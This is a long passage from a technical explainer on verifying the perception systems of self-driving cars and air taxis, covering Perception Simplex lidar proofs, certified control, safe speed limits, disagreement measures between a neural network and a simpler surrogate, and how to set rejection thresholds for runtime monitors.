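3. If the slope differs from the previous one by more than a threshold, here 10 degrees, it marks the upper point as part of an obstacle.
4. It marks all higher points in that column as obstacle points too.

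The central theorem states when this rule will detect an obstacle. It starts with an upright obstacle on a flat road and a sensor without measurement errors. A laser that points down at an angle ξ from a sensor at height H passes a distance D at the height

H − D · tan ξ.

This shows which beams hit an obstacle of a given height. If two or more beams hit the obstacle, the rule always detects it. Suppose the line from the last ground point to the first obstacle point has a slope of α degrees. The road up to that ground point is flat, so the first change of slope is α. The line between the two obstacle points is vertical, so the second change is 90 − α. The two changes add up to 90 degrees, so at least one is 45 degrees or more, well above the threshold. If only one beam hits the obstacle, the rule detects it only when α itself exceeds the threshold.

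For example, take a sensor 2.2 metres above the road and an obstacle 30 metres away. One beam hits the road at 28 metres, the next would hit the obstacle 15 centimetres above the road, and the one after that would hit it at 46 centimetres. A box 30 centimetres tall reflects only one beam. The slope from the last ground point to that reflection is arctan(0.15/2), or about 4 degrees, so the algorithm classifies the box as road. A box half a metre tall reflects two beams, so the algorithm detects it.

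Bansal and colleagues then extend the theorem to obstacles that lean, obstacles with a gap underneath, roads that change slope and small errors in the measured distance. The algorithm still classifies a surface that rises at less than the threshold angle as road. The smallest detectable height jumps up and down with distance because the beams are separate, so the researchers use a straight line above all the jumps as an upper bound. The algorithm is certain to detect an obstacle of height y at distance x if y ≥ kx + b, where k and b depend on the sensor and the settings. For the 64-laser sensor used to record the Waymo Open Dataset, a public collection of driving recordings, the smallest detectable height itself, rather than the upper bound, stayed below half a metre out to 75 metres.

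The proof depends on three constraints. First, every beam that hits something solid within range must return a signal, which excludes smoke and heavy fog as well as extremely reflective, absorbent or transparent surfaces. Second, the obstacle must be too wide to fit between two neighbouring columns of points. For the Waymo sensor, the minimum width at 75 metres is about 17 centimetres. The coarser sensor in the group's simulations took one column per degree, so the minimum at 21 metres is about 37 centimetres, and a post could go undetected. Third, at least one point must fall on the road in front of the obstacle. The lowest beam of the Waymo roof sensor reaches the road 6.7 metres ahead, so another sensor must cover anything closer.

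### From detection to a speed limit

The supervisor in Perception Simplex compares the two lists of obstacles whenever either one changes. For each obstacle on the surrogate's list that the main model's list doesn't cover, it works out everywhere the obstacle could be while the car is stopping, given the obstacle's position, speed and greatest possible acceleration. If any of these positions overlap with the car's planned path, the supervisor rejects the prediction and the car brakes. Otherwise the main system stays in control.

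The guarantee therefore covers obstacles the main model fails to detect, but not obstacles it detects and handles badly. Bansal and colleagues give the example of a deer that jumps in front of the car. If the main model misses the deer, the supervisor brakes. Once the main model detects the deer, the supervisor stops braking, even if the car then hits it. Hitting the deer might be better than hitting another vehicle, and the surrogate can't determine whether it is.

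Braking only helps if the car is slow enough to stop within the distance at which the surrogate is certain to detect an obstacle. Let L be the latency, the time between the moment an obstacle becomes detectable and the moment the brakes act, and let a be the deceleration. At speed v, the car travels vL metres before braking and v²/(2a) metres while braking. If D is the distance available, the highest safe speed satisfies vL + v²/(2a) = D. Solving for v gives

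v = √((aL)² + 2aD) − aL.

The final theorem in Perception Simplex states that a car travelling below this speed will avoid every stationary obstacle of at least a specified height that the main model misses, as long as the constraints hold.

In their simulation, Bansal and colleagues assumed a deceleration of 7.5 m/s², a latency of 0.01 seconds and obstacles at least 0.75 metres high, the height of the back of a sedan. This gave a speed limit of 17.7 m/s, or 64 km/h, which implies a distance D of about 21.1 metres, much less than the lidar's range of 100 metres. The simulated lidar had only 32 lasers over 41 degrees, so if they were evenly spaced, neighbouring beams would be about half a metre apart at 21 metres. A person lying on the road is lower than 0.75 metres, so the surrogate can guarantee detection only at a shorter distance, which would lower the speed limit.

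The latency of 0.01 seconds is too short because the theorem requires the worst-case latency, and the two parts of the safety software took up to 38 and 10 milliseconds in the researchers' measurements. Those figures exclude the time spent waiting for data. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* gives 10 scans per second as a typical lidar rate, so waiting for a scan can add another 100 milliseconds. *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026), the follow-up to Perception Simplex, used only two scans per second in its main simulation, so the wait alone could last half a second. Real brakes add further delay because they need time to build up pressure.

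The first row of the table gives the limit under the original assumptions, and the other rows recalculate it using the same formula with different values. The figure for a wet road is an assumption, and the one for haze is explained below.

| Situation | a (m/s²) | L (s) | D (m) | Speed limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original assumptions | 7.5 | 0.01 | 21.1 | 17.7 m/s (64 km/h) |
| Longest measured computing time | 7.5 | 0.048 | 21.1 | 17.4 m/s (63 km/h) |
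| The same, plus one lidar scan | 7.5 | 0.148 | 21.1 | 16.7 m/s (60 km/h) |
| Half a second in total | 7.5 | 0.5 | 21.1 | 14.4 m/s (52 km/h) |
| Half a second, wet road | 4 | 0.5 | 21.1 | 11.1 m/s (40 km/h) |
| Half a second, haze | 7.5 | 0.5 | 9.9 | 9.0 m/s (32 km/h) |

The difference between 64 and 52 km/h matters because a car travelling at 64 km/h with a latency of half a second would have only about 12 metres left for braking and would hit the obstacle at roughly 11 m/s, or 41 km/h.

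A better sensor raises the limit more than faster software does. If the surrogate could detect every obstacle of the required height out to 75 metres, as the calculation for the Waymo sensor suggests, the limit would be about 108 km/h even with half a second of latency.

### The evidence from recordings and simulations

Bansal and colleagues also ran the detector on real lidar data from 16 clear-weather scenes picked at random from the Waymo collection. The frames contained 98,224 labelled obstacles. Removing those too close for the roof sensor to detect left 93,030, of which 7,565 posed a risk of collision. The automatic evaluation counted 7,402 of those 7,565 as detected.

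The researchers inspected the other 163 by hand. They concluded that 153 were labeled wrongly, because the box was larger than the obstacle or in the wrong place. The remaining ten were consecutive frames of one vehicle that the algorithm had split into two boxes. They counted all 163 as detected, which left no misses.

The hand review probably got most of these cases right, since a labelled box that extends well beyond the laser points on a car is easy to see. But it covered only the apparent failures, so it would have missed any poor detections that passed the automatic check because the labelled box was too small. The labels also cover mainly vehicles, pedestrians and cyclists, almost all taller than the half-metre bound, so the result is weak evidence about objects such as a lost tyre or a person lying down.

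Zero misses in 7,565 trials is also weaker evidence than it seems, because the same car appears in frame after frame and the trials aren't independent. If a system has no failures in n independent trials, its true failure rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence, which would be 0.04% for 7,565 trials. But if each obstacle appeared in 50 frames on average, the test covered only about 150 different obstacles, and the bound rises to 2%. If each of the 16 scenes counts as a single trial, the data can't rule out a miss in up to 17% of scenes. This evidence alone would be far from enough to show that a neural network is safe. The lidar detector also has a proof, so the recordings mainly need to show that a real sensor meets the constraints in clear weather, and they do support that.

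The simulations tested the whole arrangement. A car approached a stationary vehicle at one of eight speeds, from 5 to 40 m/s, and from one of ten distances, from 10 to 100 metres. The researchers ran each combination ten times in each of three configurations, for a total of 2,400 runs. In the first configuration the main system drove alone, and in the second the car braked from the start. They tested the supervisor only in the third, which had 800 runs, by deleting the obstacle from the main model's output.

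Below the limit of 17.7 m/s, the outcomes with deleted obstacles were the same as when the car braked from the start, as the theorem predicts. Some combinations of speed and distance leave no chance of stopping even with immediate braking, since a car travelling at 15 m/s needs at least 15 metres. The tests included only three speeds below the limit (5, 10 and 15 m/s), and the next was 20 m/s, so they don't show whether the limit is correct.

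### Fog, movement and false alarms

Fog weakens the guarantee quickly. A laser pulse loses strength exponentially with distance, at a rate that depends on the air. A lidar needs a minimum signal, so a rate of loss ten times higher cuts its range to a tenth. With the typical values that Bansal and colleagues cite, a range of 100 metres falls to 10 metres in haze and 1 metre in dense fog. Subtracting a safety margin of 0.1 metres gives the 9.9 metres in the table for haze. In dense fog the formula still produces a low speed, but the proof no longer applies, because the simulated roof sensor's lowest beam meets the road 3.9 metres ahead, which is out of range, and so returns no ground point. The guarantee also requires the car to know its lidar's current range. Bansal and colleagues leave that to other research, so another component, perhaps a reliability model, has to detect the fog in time.

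The theorem covers only obstacles that stand still or move away from the car, which excludes oncoming cars and pedestrians who step off the kerb. Bansal and colleagues kept this restriction in 2026 and argued that the theorem is still useful on motorways where a barrier separates oncoming traffic. That is fair for traffic that moves ahead in its own lane, but the proof doesn't cover a car that cuts in from the side. Motorway speeds would also require a much better lidar than the one in the original simulation.

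The proof also covers only part of the surrogate, the step that separates obstacles from the ground. The software then filters out noise and groups points into obstacles before it compares the lists, and the original paper states that these later steps haven't been verified. If a noise filter deleted the few points on a small obstacle, the car wouldn't brake even though the ground rule had worked as proved.

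These later steps exist to reduce false alarms, which the proof doesn't limit either. In the first study, an obstacle in the next lane had little effect on the car's speed, but in the follow-up, the surrogate often stopped the car unnecessarily. The car with Perception Simplex finished only one of ten simulated drives past an obstacle in the next lane that the main model had missed. The main system alone finished all ten, with no need to brake because the obstacle wasn't in the way. The researchers ended a run as soon as the car made an emergency stop, so the results don't show how long a real car would have been delayed.

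The 2026 design reduces these false rejections by giving the surrogate the lane positions. The supervisor brakes for an obstacle in the car's own lane, only releases the accelerator for one in the next lane, and ignores anything further away. With this change, the car finished seven of the ten drives. When the missed obstacle was in the car's lane, the car stopped in time in all ten runs, as it did with Perception Simplex.

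The lane positions come from the neural network, which a verified safety component normally may not use. Bansal and colleagues allow it if the borrowed function is independent of obstacle detection, meaning neither feeds into the other. The surrogate may not use anything that feeds into the main model's obstacle detector, because one fault there could disable both detectors. They prove that under this condition, if only obstacle detection fails, the car is as safe as with Perception Simplex.

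If lane detection fails at the same time as obstacle detection, the new design is worse. Suppose a lane fault alone leads to an accident with probability f₁, a missed obstacle without a supervisor does so with probability f₂, and a lane fault misleads the surrogate with probability f₃. When both faults occur, the accident probability is f₁ with Perception Simplex and f₁ + f₂f₃(1 − f₁) with the new design. For f₁ = 0.5, f₂ = 0.8 and f₃ = 0.5, it rises from 50% to 70%. Bansal and colleagues regard the extra risk as marginal and compare lane detection to the brakes, which a car also needs to drive safely. The comparison isn't very convincing, because engineers can verify brakes in ways they can't verify a neural network. Bansal and colleagues' definition also counts the lane positions and the obstacle list as independent, but in the experiment both came from the same network, so glare that corrupts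 one may well corrupt the other.

*Synergistic Perception and Control Simplex for Verifiable Safe Vertical Landing* (2023) adapts the lidar method to an air taxi descending onto a landing spot. The road version can assume that the lowest beam hits the ground, but an obstacle may be on the landing spot, so the detector handles that case separately.

### Evidence from the main system

Jackson and colleagues decided against giving a monitor its own simplified perception, as Perception Simplex does. They want a monitor to be verifiable, tolerant (it intervenes only when necessary) and sensitive (it prevents collisions in a wide range of normal conditions), and they argue that a monitor with its own perception can't be all three. For example, in falling snow, many laser points come from snowflakes close to the car. If the monitor brakes only when at least 10% of the points are close, it will miss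 a motorcycle that blocks fewer than that. A lower threshold makes it brake for snow. Software that can tell snow from a motorcycle would solve the problem but may be too complex to verify.

The false alarms in Perception Simplex are consistent with this argument, since a simple, sensitive detector stopped the car for obstacles that weren't in the car's path. But the argument isn't a proof, and how much tolerance a simple detector must give up depends on the sensor and the road.

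Their alternative, certified control, relies on the fact that checking an answer is often much easier than finding it. The main system selects lidar points as evidence that the road ahead is clear and hands them to a small checker. The lidar unit is supposed to sign each point digitally, so that the main system can leave points out but can't invent any. In the snow example, the main system removes the snowflakes with whatever software it likes, and the checker runs three tests on the points that remain:

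- Every point is at least as far away as the car's stopping distance.
- The points reach from one side of the lane to the other, and from the bottom of the checked area to the top.
- The gaps between neighbouring points are smaller than a set limit.

If the points pass the checker's tests, the lane contains no obstacle within the stopping distance that is wider than the gaps between points. For example, if neighbouring points are at most 20 centimetres apart, any wider obstacle would block at least one beam, and that beam would return a distance shorter than the stopping distance. But the checker has already confirmed that no point is that close. Jackson and colleagues proved this guarantee by hand and also checked it with Z3, an automatic theorem prover, for rows of up to about 100 points. They proved separately that the checker's code carries out the tests correctly.

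The checker has 32 lines of code, while the software that prepares the evidence has 2,162. Most of the difference comes from two general-purpose libraries, and the researchers' own code for preparing the evidence is only 98 lines. The checker's size advantage would probably be clearer in a real car, where the main system includes large neural networks.

The researchers tested the method on a one-tenth-scale model car, with paper confetti as snow. The checker accepted the evidence when the road behind the confetti was clear. The researchers then changed the main system so that it wrongly removed thin obstacles (plastic cables). This left a gap in the lidar points, and the checker rejected the evidence. Very heavy snow would also leave gaps, so the car would stop on a clear road. A bug that prevents the main system from preparing good evidence has the same effect. The checker can't distinguish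 a paper bag from a rock, and an obstacle that is very thin in one direction can fit between the points. The test car also didn't yet sign its lidar data, although signing and checking 100 points took only 1.4 milliseconds with the fastest method measured.

In *Certified Perception for Autonomous Cars*, Guajardo, Bryan and colleagues extend the evidence to individual objects. The main system groups the lidar points into objects and gives each object a velocity. The checker tests whether the points in a group are close together and move at similar speeds, whether the view ahead has any holes, and whether points labelled as road are at road height. It also calculates whether the car can stop before reaching each object.

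In a simulated scenario based on the Tempe crash, the main system correctly separated the bicycle from its surroundings, but the checker found that the bicycle was too close for the car's speed and called for emergency braking. Perception Simplex would not have intervened, because both of its lists would have contained the bicycle. The checker needs a velocity for every lidar point, but an ordinary lidar measures only distance. It also can't detect when the main system splits one object into several, and it doesn't yet account for sensor noise.

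Cameras are harder to include because a single pixel isn't physical evidence of anything. Jackson and colleagues built a checker for lane lines that tests whether the main system's proposed lines are parallel and the right distance apart, and whether the image shows markings in those places. On recordings from openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance system, it found several errors, all of which openpilot corrected within a few seconds. It also rejected correct lines when other cars hid the markings or the paint had faded. Each check took about 0.18 seconds on a laptop, which is too slow for a car.

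This checker's code has not been proved correct yet, and such a proof wouldn't show that two bright stripes are really lane markings. The paper mentions cars that steered towards concrete barriers because bands of sunlight looked like lane lines. For such cases, lidar points were added to show whether the lines lie on the ground. But the main system still had to work out where the ground was, and the checker couldn't confirm the result.

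### Proofs with a stand-in for the network

Another approach is to leave the network unchanged and work out how accurate it must be for the vehicle to stay safe. In *Verifying Controllers with Vision-based Perception Using Safe Approximate Abstractions*, Hsieh, Li and colleagues studied a car that follows a lane with a camera. Its network, LaneNet, estimates the car's distance from the middle of the lane and its heading error, and a short program turns these into a steering angle. Existing tools can analyse the steering program and the car's motion, but not the network, which takes images of 512 by 256 pixels. The largest images in any comparable proof that the researchers knew of were 16 by 16 pixels, in black and white.

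A simple surrogate replaces the camera and network. For each true position of the car, it allows a set of possible estimates. The set is centred on the network's typical estimate, which a linear formula predicts from the true position. The formula is fitted to the network's output on many images, separately for each region of positions. The set is as large as it can be while still meeting the safety requirement that the car stays in its lane, whichever estimate in the set the steering program receives.

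Suppose the car is 50 centimetres left of the centre and the network typically reports 45. The analysis might show that the car stays safe with any estimate between 25 and 65 centimetres, and this range becomes the set. A program-analysis tool then confirms that the car with the surrogate can't leave the lane.

This proves that the vehicle is safe with the stand-in, but it applies to the real network only if the network's estimates always fall inside the sets. Hsieh and colleagues say that proving this is beyond current methods, so they measure how often the estimates fall inside the sets, which they call precision. In parts of the range of positions they tested, precision was above 90%, with a probability of at least 0.9. They conclude that the whole system is safe in those parts because the stand-in probably covers everything the network does there. This conclusion is too strong. If 10%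 of estimates fall outside the sets, a network processing ten camera frames a second produces about one such estimate every second, and the proof doesn't cover it. Most of these estimates will be harmless, but this has only been observed in a simulator, not proved.

Precision was sometimes low when the car was in the middle of the lane and pointing straight ahead, where it is safest. The 2021 version of the work attributes poor matches to the strict requirement used to define the sets. The car's position must never get worse from one step to the next, so a car in the perfect position has almost no room for error, even though a small mistake there would do no harm. A less strict requirement would allow larger sets at those positions.

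Like the surrogate in *GAS*, the stand-in needs the vehicle's true position, so it is useful during development but not on the road. Each set is a readable accuracy requirement for the network at one position. Engineers can look up the light and road surfaces in which the network fails to meet it, then improve the network for those conditions or exclude them from the operational design domain.

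## How disagreement is measured and a prediction rejected

A supervisor rejects a prediction when the outputs of the main model and the surrogate differ by more than a threshold. The measure of difference depends on the type of output. The threshold is harder to choose than the measure because a surrogate is usually less accurate than the main model, in which case most disagreements are the surrogate's mistakes.

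### Labels, boxes and distances

Labels are the simplest case, since two labels for the same traffic light either match or don't. In *Fail-Controlled Classifiers*, Khokhar, Zoppi and colleagues define the disagreement between two classifiers as the share of test cases for which they predict different labels. They separately count double faults, cases where both classifiers are wrong. On a yes/no question, both classifiers give the same wrong answer in every double fault. With more classes, they can make different mistakes. If the main model classifies a red light as green and the surrogate classifies it as amber, the labels differ, so the supervisor still rejects the prediction.

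Many classifiers also output a probability for each class. A common measure of the distance between two such lists, p and q, is

½ · Σ |pᵢ − qᵢ|

The distance between the two models' lists of class probabilities is 0 if the lists are identical and 1 if they have no class in common. If the main model gives 90% for a car and 10% for a pedestrian, and the surrogate gives 55% and 45%, both label the object a car, but the distance is 0.35 because the surrogate came much closer to choosing "pedestrian". The labels can also differ when the distance is small. If one model gives 51% and 49% and the other gives 49% and 51%, the distance is only 0.02. The measure works only if a probability means much the same in both models. A neural network's probabilities are often too high, while a decision tree's are usually just the shares of training examples in each class at the leaf the input reaches.

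For object detectors, the supervisor must first match boxes that mark the same object. The usual measure is intersection over union, the area that two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. If two boxes of the same size are offset horizontally by a third of their width, the result is 0.5, a common minimum for a match. A distant pedestrian's box may be only 30 pixels wide, so a horizontal error of more than 10 pixels turns a correct detection into two unmatched boxes.

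Intersection over union also works badly when the surrogate detects only part of an object. Lidar may register just the rear of a car, a strip 1.8 metres wide and half a metre deep, while the main model draws a box for the whole car, 4.5 metres long. Their intersection over union, measured from above, is 0.11, even though both are right. It makes more sense to measure how much of the surrogate's obstacle lies inside the main model's boxes, which here is all of it.

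The disagreement measure for segmentation networks needs a similar correction. A pedestrian 60 metres away may cover a few hundred of an image's two million pixels, so the share of pixels that the two models classify differently hardly changes if the main model misses that person. A more useful measure is the size of the largest patch of disagreement in the vehicle's path.

Differences in estimated distance matter more for near objects than for far ones. A car travelling at 14 metres per second has to brake at 3.3 m/s² to stop within 30 metres and at 4.5 m/s² to stop within 22 metres. If the estimates are 100 and 92 metres, the same eight-metre difference raises the required braking only from 1.0 to 1.1 m/s². Comparing the braking that each estimate requires therefore measures disagreement better than subtracting the distances. The supervisor should also allow for the usual errors of both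 sensors. If the camera estimate is typically off by two metres and the lidar by ten centimetres, a difference of five metres is 2.5 times the normal error, which is unusual but will occur regularly at many frames per second.

### Rejecting only the less cautious answer

In a one-sided test, the supervisor rejects a prediction only if the main model is less cautious than the surrogate. For distance, it rejects the prediction if the main model places an obstacle further away than the surrogate does, by more than the tolerance. For object lists, it rejects the prediction if the surrogate reports an obstacle that the main model does not. The supervisor in Perception Simplex works this way.

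A one-sided test doesn't reject a correct detection just because the surrogate missed the object. If the main model detects a cyclist and the surrogate doesn't, the car still brakes. But the test also doesn't catch the main model's false alarms.

For some outputs, neither model's prediction is the more cautious one. If the main model places the lane 30 centimetres further left than the surrogate does, following whichever model is wrong could take the car out of its lane, so the test has to be two-sided. Traffic lights are easier because red is nearly always the more cautious answer.

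### Comparing the same moment

The two models rarely process data from the same moment. A camera may take 30 images a second while a lidar completes ten scans, and a large network may take longer to run than a simple program. If the supervisor compares the latest result from each model, it may be comparing the scene at two different moments. Two cars driving towards each other, each at 50 km/h, get 1.4 metres closer in 50 milliseconds, which is enough to separate two boxes that should match.

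Each result needs the time at which the sensor recorded the data, so that the supervisor can move one set of objects forward to the time of the other by adding speed multiplied by the time difference. This requires a speed for each object, and if the speed comes from the main model, the surrogate's result is no longer fully independent. The supervisor can instead increase the tolerance by the greatest distance an object could have moved, but this hides some real disagreements.

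*A Method for the Runtime Validation of AI-based Environment Perception* (Aslam, Buragohain et al., 2024) describes a monitor that compares a list of objects from a camera with one from a lidar. If an object has no match in the other list, the monitor waits for a set time in case the slower sensor supplies one, and reports an inconsistency only if none arrives. This avoids alarms caused by different sensor speeds, but delays every justified alarm by the full waiting time.

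### A million frames

To see how many predictions a supervisor can reject, suppose both models decide whether there is an obstacle in the vehicle's path. Over 1,000,000 frames, the main model is wrong 2,000 times and the surrogate 30,000 times. If their errors are independent, the surrogate is wrong on 3% of frames whether or not the main model is right.

| | Surrogate right | Surrogate wrong | Total |
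|---|---|---|---|
| Main model right | 968,060 accepted | 29,940 false rejections | 998,000 |
| Main model wrong | 1,940 errors caught | 60 shared errors accepted | 2,000 |
| Total | 970,000 | 30,000 | 1,000,000 |

The supervisor catches 97% of the main model's errors. It accepts 968,120 predictions (96.8%), of which 60 are wrong, so the error rate falls from 0.2% for the main model alone to about 0.006% among accepted predictions.

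Of the 31,880 rejections, only 6% are justified. At ten frames a second, a million frames take about 28 hours, so the supervisor rejects about 1,150 predictions an hour, or one every three seconds. A vehicle can't brake that often, so a supervisor with these error rates can't act on single frames.

A somewhat more accurate surrogate doesn't solve this. If errors are independent, the surrogate must be as accurate as the main model for half of the rejections to be justified. A surrogate that accurate would probably be another large network, without the advantages of a simple model.

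A one-sided test, which rejects a prediction only if the main model reports a clear road and the surrogate reports an obstacle, helps only a little. Suppose 10% of the frames contain an obstacle, half of the main model's errors are misses, and the surrogate is equally unreliable with and without an obstacle. False rejections then fall by about a tenth, from 29,940 to 26,970, because the road is clear in most frames and so most of the surrogate's mistakes are false alarms.

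### Waiting for several frames

Developers can reduce false rejections by requiring the disagreement to persist over several frames. In the example, the two models disagree on about 3.2% of frames. If each frame were independent of the last, three disagreements in a row would occur about 1.2 times an hour, and five in a row about once every 840 hours.

Real frames are not independent. If a wet patch of road produces a false lidar obstacle, it will probably do so again a tenth of a second later. Suppose the surrogate's 30,000 errors come in runs that last ten frames on average, with a 90% chance after each frame that the run will continue. This gives 3,000 runs, or 108 an hour. Of these, 81% last at least three frames, so the supervisor would still raise about 87 false alarms an hour. Developers therefore have to measure how long errors last on real drives, because they can't calculate this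 from the error rate per frame.

Waiting for a third frame also leaves less distance for braking. At ten frames a second, that frame arrives 0.2 seconds after the first. If the original latency was half a second, this extra delay would lower the speed limit calculated earlier for the Perception Simplex lidar from 52 to 48 km/h. But waiting lets the supervisor ignore errors that last only one or two frames, most of which would have done no harm.

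The count of disagreements has to follow one obstacle from frame to frame. In the Tempe crash, the software discarded the woman's earlier positions whenever it changed her class. A supervisor that restarted its count after every change of class could similarly never reach three, so it should track each obstacle by position. Allowing gaps also helps, for example by requiring disagreement in three of the last five frames, because a surrogate may briefly lose a real obstacle.

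A rejected prediction can be treated like one missed message in a railway control system. Khokhar and colleagues describe how components in these systems exchange signals in regular cycles, and the system considers a component faulty only after many cycles without a message.

### Trading acceptance against errors

Most supervisors don't have a simple yes/no disagreement. They have a score, and a stricter threshold rejects more predictions. Let aᵢ be 1 if the supervisor accepts prediction i and 0 if it rejects it, and let eᵢ be 1 if the prediction is wrong and 0 if it is right. For N predictions,

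acceptance rate = Σ aᵢ / N

residual error rate = Σ aᵢeᵢ / Σ aᵢ

Some papers divide the accepted errors by all N predictions instead. That figure is easy to misread because it falls even if the supervisor rejects predictions at random. With the definition used here, random rejection leaves the residual error rate unchanged on average, so any improvement shows that the supervisor rejects wrong predictions more often than correct ones.

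C. K. Chow's work on pattern recognition, published in 1957 and 1970, gives the best rule when the probabilities are known, which is to reject a prediction if the probability of an error multiplied by the loss from an error is greater than the loss from a rejection. In the million-frame example, the main model is wrong in about 6% of disagreements, so rejecting its prediction is worthwhile only if the loss from a rejection is less than about 6% of the loss from an accepted error. Emergency braking to prevent a one-frame error would not meet this condition, but braking for a pedestrian the main model has missed for half a second probably would.

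In 2010, Ran El-Yaniv and Yair Wiener studied the same problem for classifiers that learn from data and called it selective classification. They described each rejection rule by a curve that plots the residual error rate against the acceptance rate. With a good score, the error rate falls steeply as the supervisor starts to reject predictions, because the first ones it rejects are mostly wrong.

The simplest score is the main model's own confidence. In an example from Khokhar and colleagues, a classifier is 91% confident that some network traffic is normal. A threshold of 99% rejects this prediction, while thresholds of 90% and 70% accept it. But this rule can't catch errors made with confidence above the threshold. Scholz, Hauer and colleagues, in *Improvement of Rejection for AI Safety through Loss-Based Monitoring*, regard these overconfident errors as the most dangerous kind, since the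 rest of the system will rely on them.

Scholz and colleagues trained a second network to recognise inputs on which the first performs badly. They ran the first network on extra labelled images and computed its loss, −ln(p), where p is the probability it gave to the correct class. If the loss is below about 0.69, p is above 0.5, so the correct class has the highest probability and the first network's answer is correct. They labelled an image unsafe if its loss was above a chosen threshold, and trained the second network to predict that label from the image alone. The second network is a reliability model because it doesn't output a class of its own.

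The method was tested on traffic signs and on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing images. According to the published counts for the clothing test, the first network alone was wrong on 12.0% of 10,000 images. With a loss threshold of 0.1, the monitor accepted the predictions for 6,291 images, and 208 of those predictions were wrong, which gives an acceptance rate of 63% and a residual error rate of 3.3%. About 27% of the rejected predictions were wrong, so the monitor reduced errors but also rejected many correct predictions.

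Acceptance rates differ widely between classes, which the average does not show. The monitor accepted only 111 of 1,000 coats, because the first network often confused coats with pullovers and shirts. If the same happened with cyclists, a vehicle could have a reasonable overall acceptance rate and still reject nearly every prediction about a cyclist. Developers should report both rates separately for each class and type of situation.

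### Setting the threshold

Developers choose the threshold using labelled frames that neither model was trained on. The most direct method is to try a threshold and count the errors among the accepted frames. Showing a residual error rate below 0.01% requires 30,000 independent accepted frames without an error, by the 3/n rule applied earlier to the Waymo recordings.

If developers try 20 thresholds and keep the best, one may pass by luck. A simple correction is to require 20 times stronger evidence for each threshold, which raises the number of frames needed to about 60,000. Developers can avoid needing the extra frames by testing the strictest threshold first, loosening it in a fixed order and stopping at the first one that fails.

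Conformal methods give a different kind of guarantee by using the order of the scores. Suppose the developers have 199 frames on which the main model was wrong. They sort these frames by disagreement score, take the tenth-lowest score as the threshold, and reject every prediction that scores at least that high. A new error's score is equally likely to take any place among the 200 scores, so the chance that it falls below the threshold is at most 10 in 200, or 5%.

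The supervisor will therefore miss no more than 5% of errors on average, whatever the score distribution. But the guarantee doesn't limit false rejections. If the surrogate agreed completely with the main model on ten or more of the 199 errors, the threshold would be zero and the supervisor would reject everything. Collecting the errors is also expensive, because a main model that is wrong 0.2% of the time needs about 100,000 labelled frames to produce 199 of them. The developers can limit false rejections by applying the same method to correct predictions instead, but they then have no guarantee about missed errors.

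These guarantees assume that future frames resemble the ones used to set the threshold. For conformal methods, the exact condition is exchangeability, meaning that every order of the old and new frames is equally likely. Driving breaks this condition. Frames from the same drive are too alike to count as separate trials, as in the Waymo test, and a threshold set in summer may fail in winter. Even when frames are exchangeable, the guarantee is an average over all driving conditions, so a supervisor that misses 5% of errors overall could miss most of those in fog. Developers also have to set the threshold again for each new version of the main model, because it makes different errors.

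### Monitors without a second answer

Two recent studies measured how well a monitor can reject errors without a surrogate, and the first also examined how changing conditions affect a threshold. In *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction*, Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (2026) trained a monitor to predict when YOLOv8, a widely used object detector, would miss at least one person in an image. The monitor compares the detector's internal activity with the output of DINO, a large general-purpose image network. Further layers convert each into a vector of 64 numbers, and the monitor rejects the image if the angle between the two vectors is too large.

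The threshold was set on separate validation images so that the monitor rejected 5% of the images in which the detector had found everyone. On ordinary test photographs, the detector alone found 64.3% of the people. Among the images the monitor accepted, the detector found 84.5%. Three methods that look for unfamiliar inputs raised the figure only to about 65%, so they barely helped with ordinary errors.

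The researchers then used the same threshold on other kinds of images. In rain, snow and fog, the monitor raised the share of people found from 66.1% to 71.4%, a much smaller gain. Across six changed styles, including sketches and cartoons, the average rose from 29.1% to 34.2%. The weather result matters more for a car than the style result. In their conclusion, the researchers claim about 85% on both familiar and new kinds of images, but their own results contradict this.

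The test images contain four people on average, and crowded images probably account for many of the misses, so a monitor can improve the 84.5% figure by rejecting crowded images. Such rejections would be a reasonable warning, but a car in a busy city centre would then lose predictions where it most needs them. The 5% limit covers only images without a miss, so the share of all images rejected is larger than 5%.

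The second study, *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, compares three monitors for landing aircraft. The first checks whether the plane's position and angles are within the range the system was designed for. The second rejects images whose brightness, saturation, detail or number of edges is extreme compared with the training images. The third checks for unusual values in the last layer of the runway detector. These monitors are not surrogates because they don't estimate where the runway is.

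The paper reports its results as shares of all images. Converted into the two rates defined above, they look less favourable:

| Monitor | Acceptance rate | Residual error rate | Justified rejections |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 20.2% | – |
| Operating conditions | 79.5% | 19.6% | 22% |
| Unfamiliar images | 80.9% | 19.9% | 21% |
| Detector's last layer | 89.4% | 18.1% | 38% |
| All three | 59.2% | 17.7% | 24% |

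The detector is wrong on 20.2% of images, so 20.2% of random rejections would be justified. The first two monitors' rejections are justified barely more often than that. All three monitors together catch almost half of the errors, but they also reject so many images the detector got right that the error rate among accepted images falls only slightly. The third monitor alone achieves nearly the same error rate and accepts about 50% more images.

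The paper argues that the monitors complement one another because together they catch nearly as many as the sum of what each catches alone. This is weak evidence, because two monitors that reject different images at random would show much the same pattern. The researchers acknowledge that availability is still too low for safety-critical systems.

The error rates are high partly because the test was strict. The detector's box had to overlap the true runway with an intersection over union of at least 0.7, and a single wrong or missing box made the whole image count as an error.

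On deliberately damaged images, the monitor for unfamiliar images sometimes left no errors, but only because it rejected every image, as it did with medium noise. With medium frosted-glass blur, the error rate was 38.6% without the monitor and about 40.6% among the images it accepted, which is worse than rejecting images at random.

### Agreement with a second model

The trust score, which Heinrich Jiang and colleagues proposed in 2018, uses a simple second model. It compares the main model's answer with that of a nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives a new input the class of the most similar training example. The score is the distance to the nearest example of any class other than the predicted one, divided by the distance to the nearest example of the predicted class. If these distances are 6 and 2, the score is 3 and the two models agree. A score below 1 means the nearest example belongs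 to a class other than the predicted one, so the models disagree. The method first removes untypical training examples, so that a single odd one can't decide the result.

The nearest-neighbour classifier is an independent surrogate because it uses the original labels. It is also easy to inspect, since an engineer can look up the stored example behind any answer. However, similarity between images is hard to measure. Raw pixels are a poor basis for it, as they are for a decision tree. The stored image nearest to one containing a pedestrian may have a similar background but no pedestrian. Scholz and colleagues report that the trust score worked on a set of very small digit images, but on MNIST it was little or no better than the main model's own confidence, and MNIST images are still tiny compared with a road scene.

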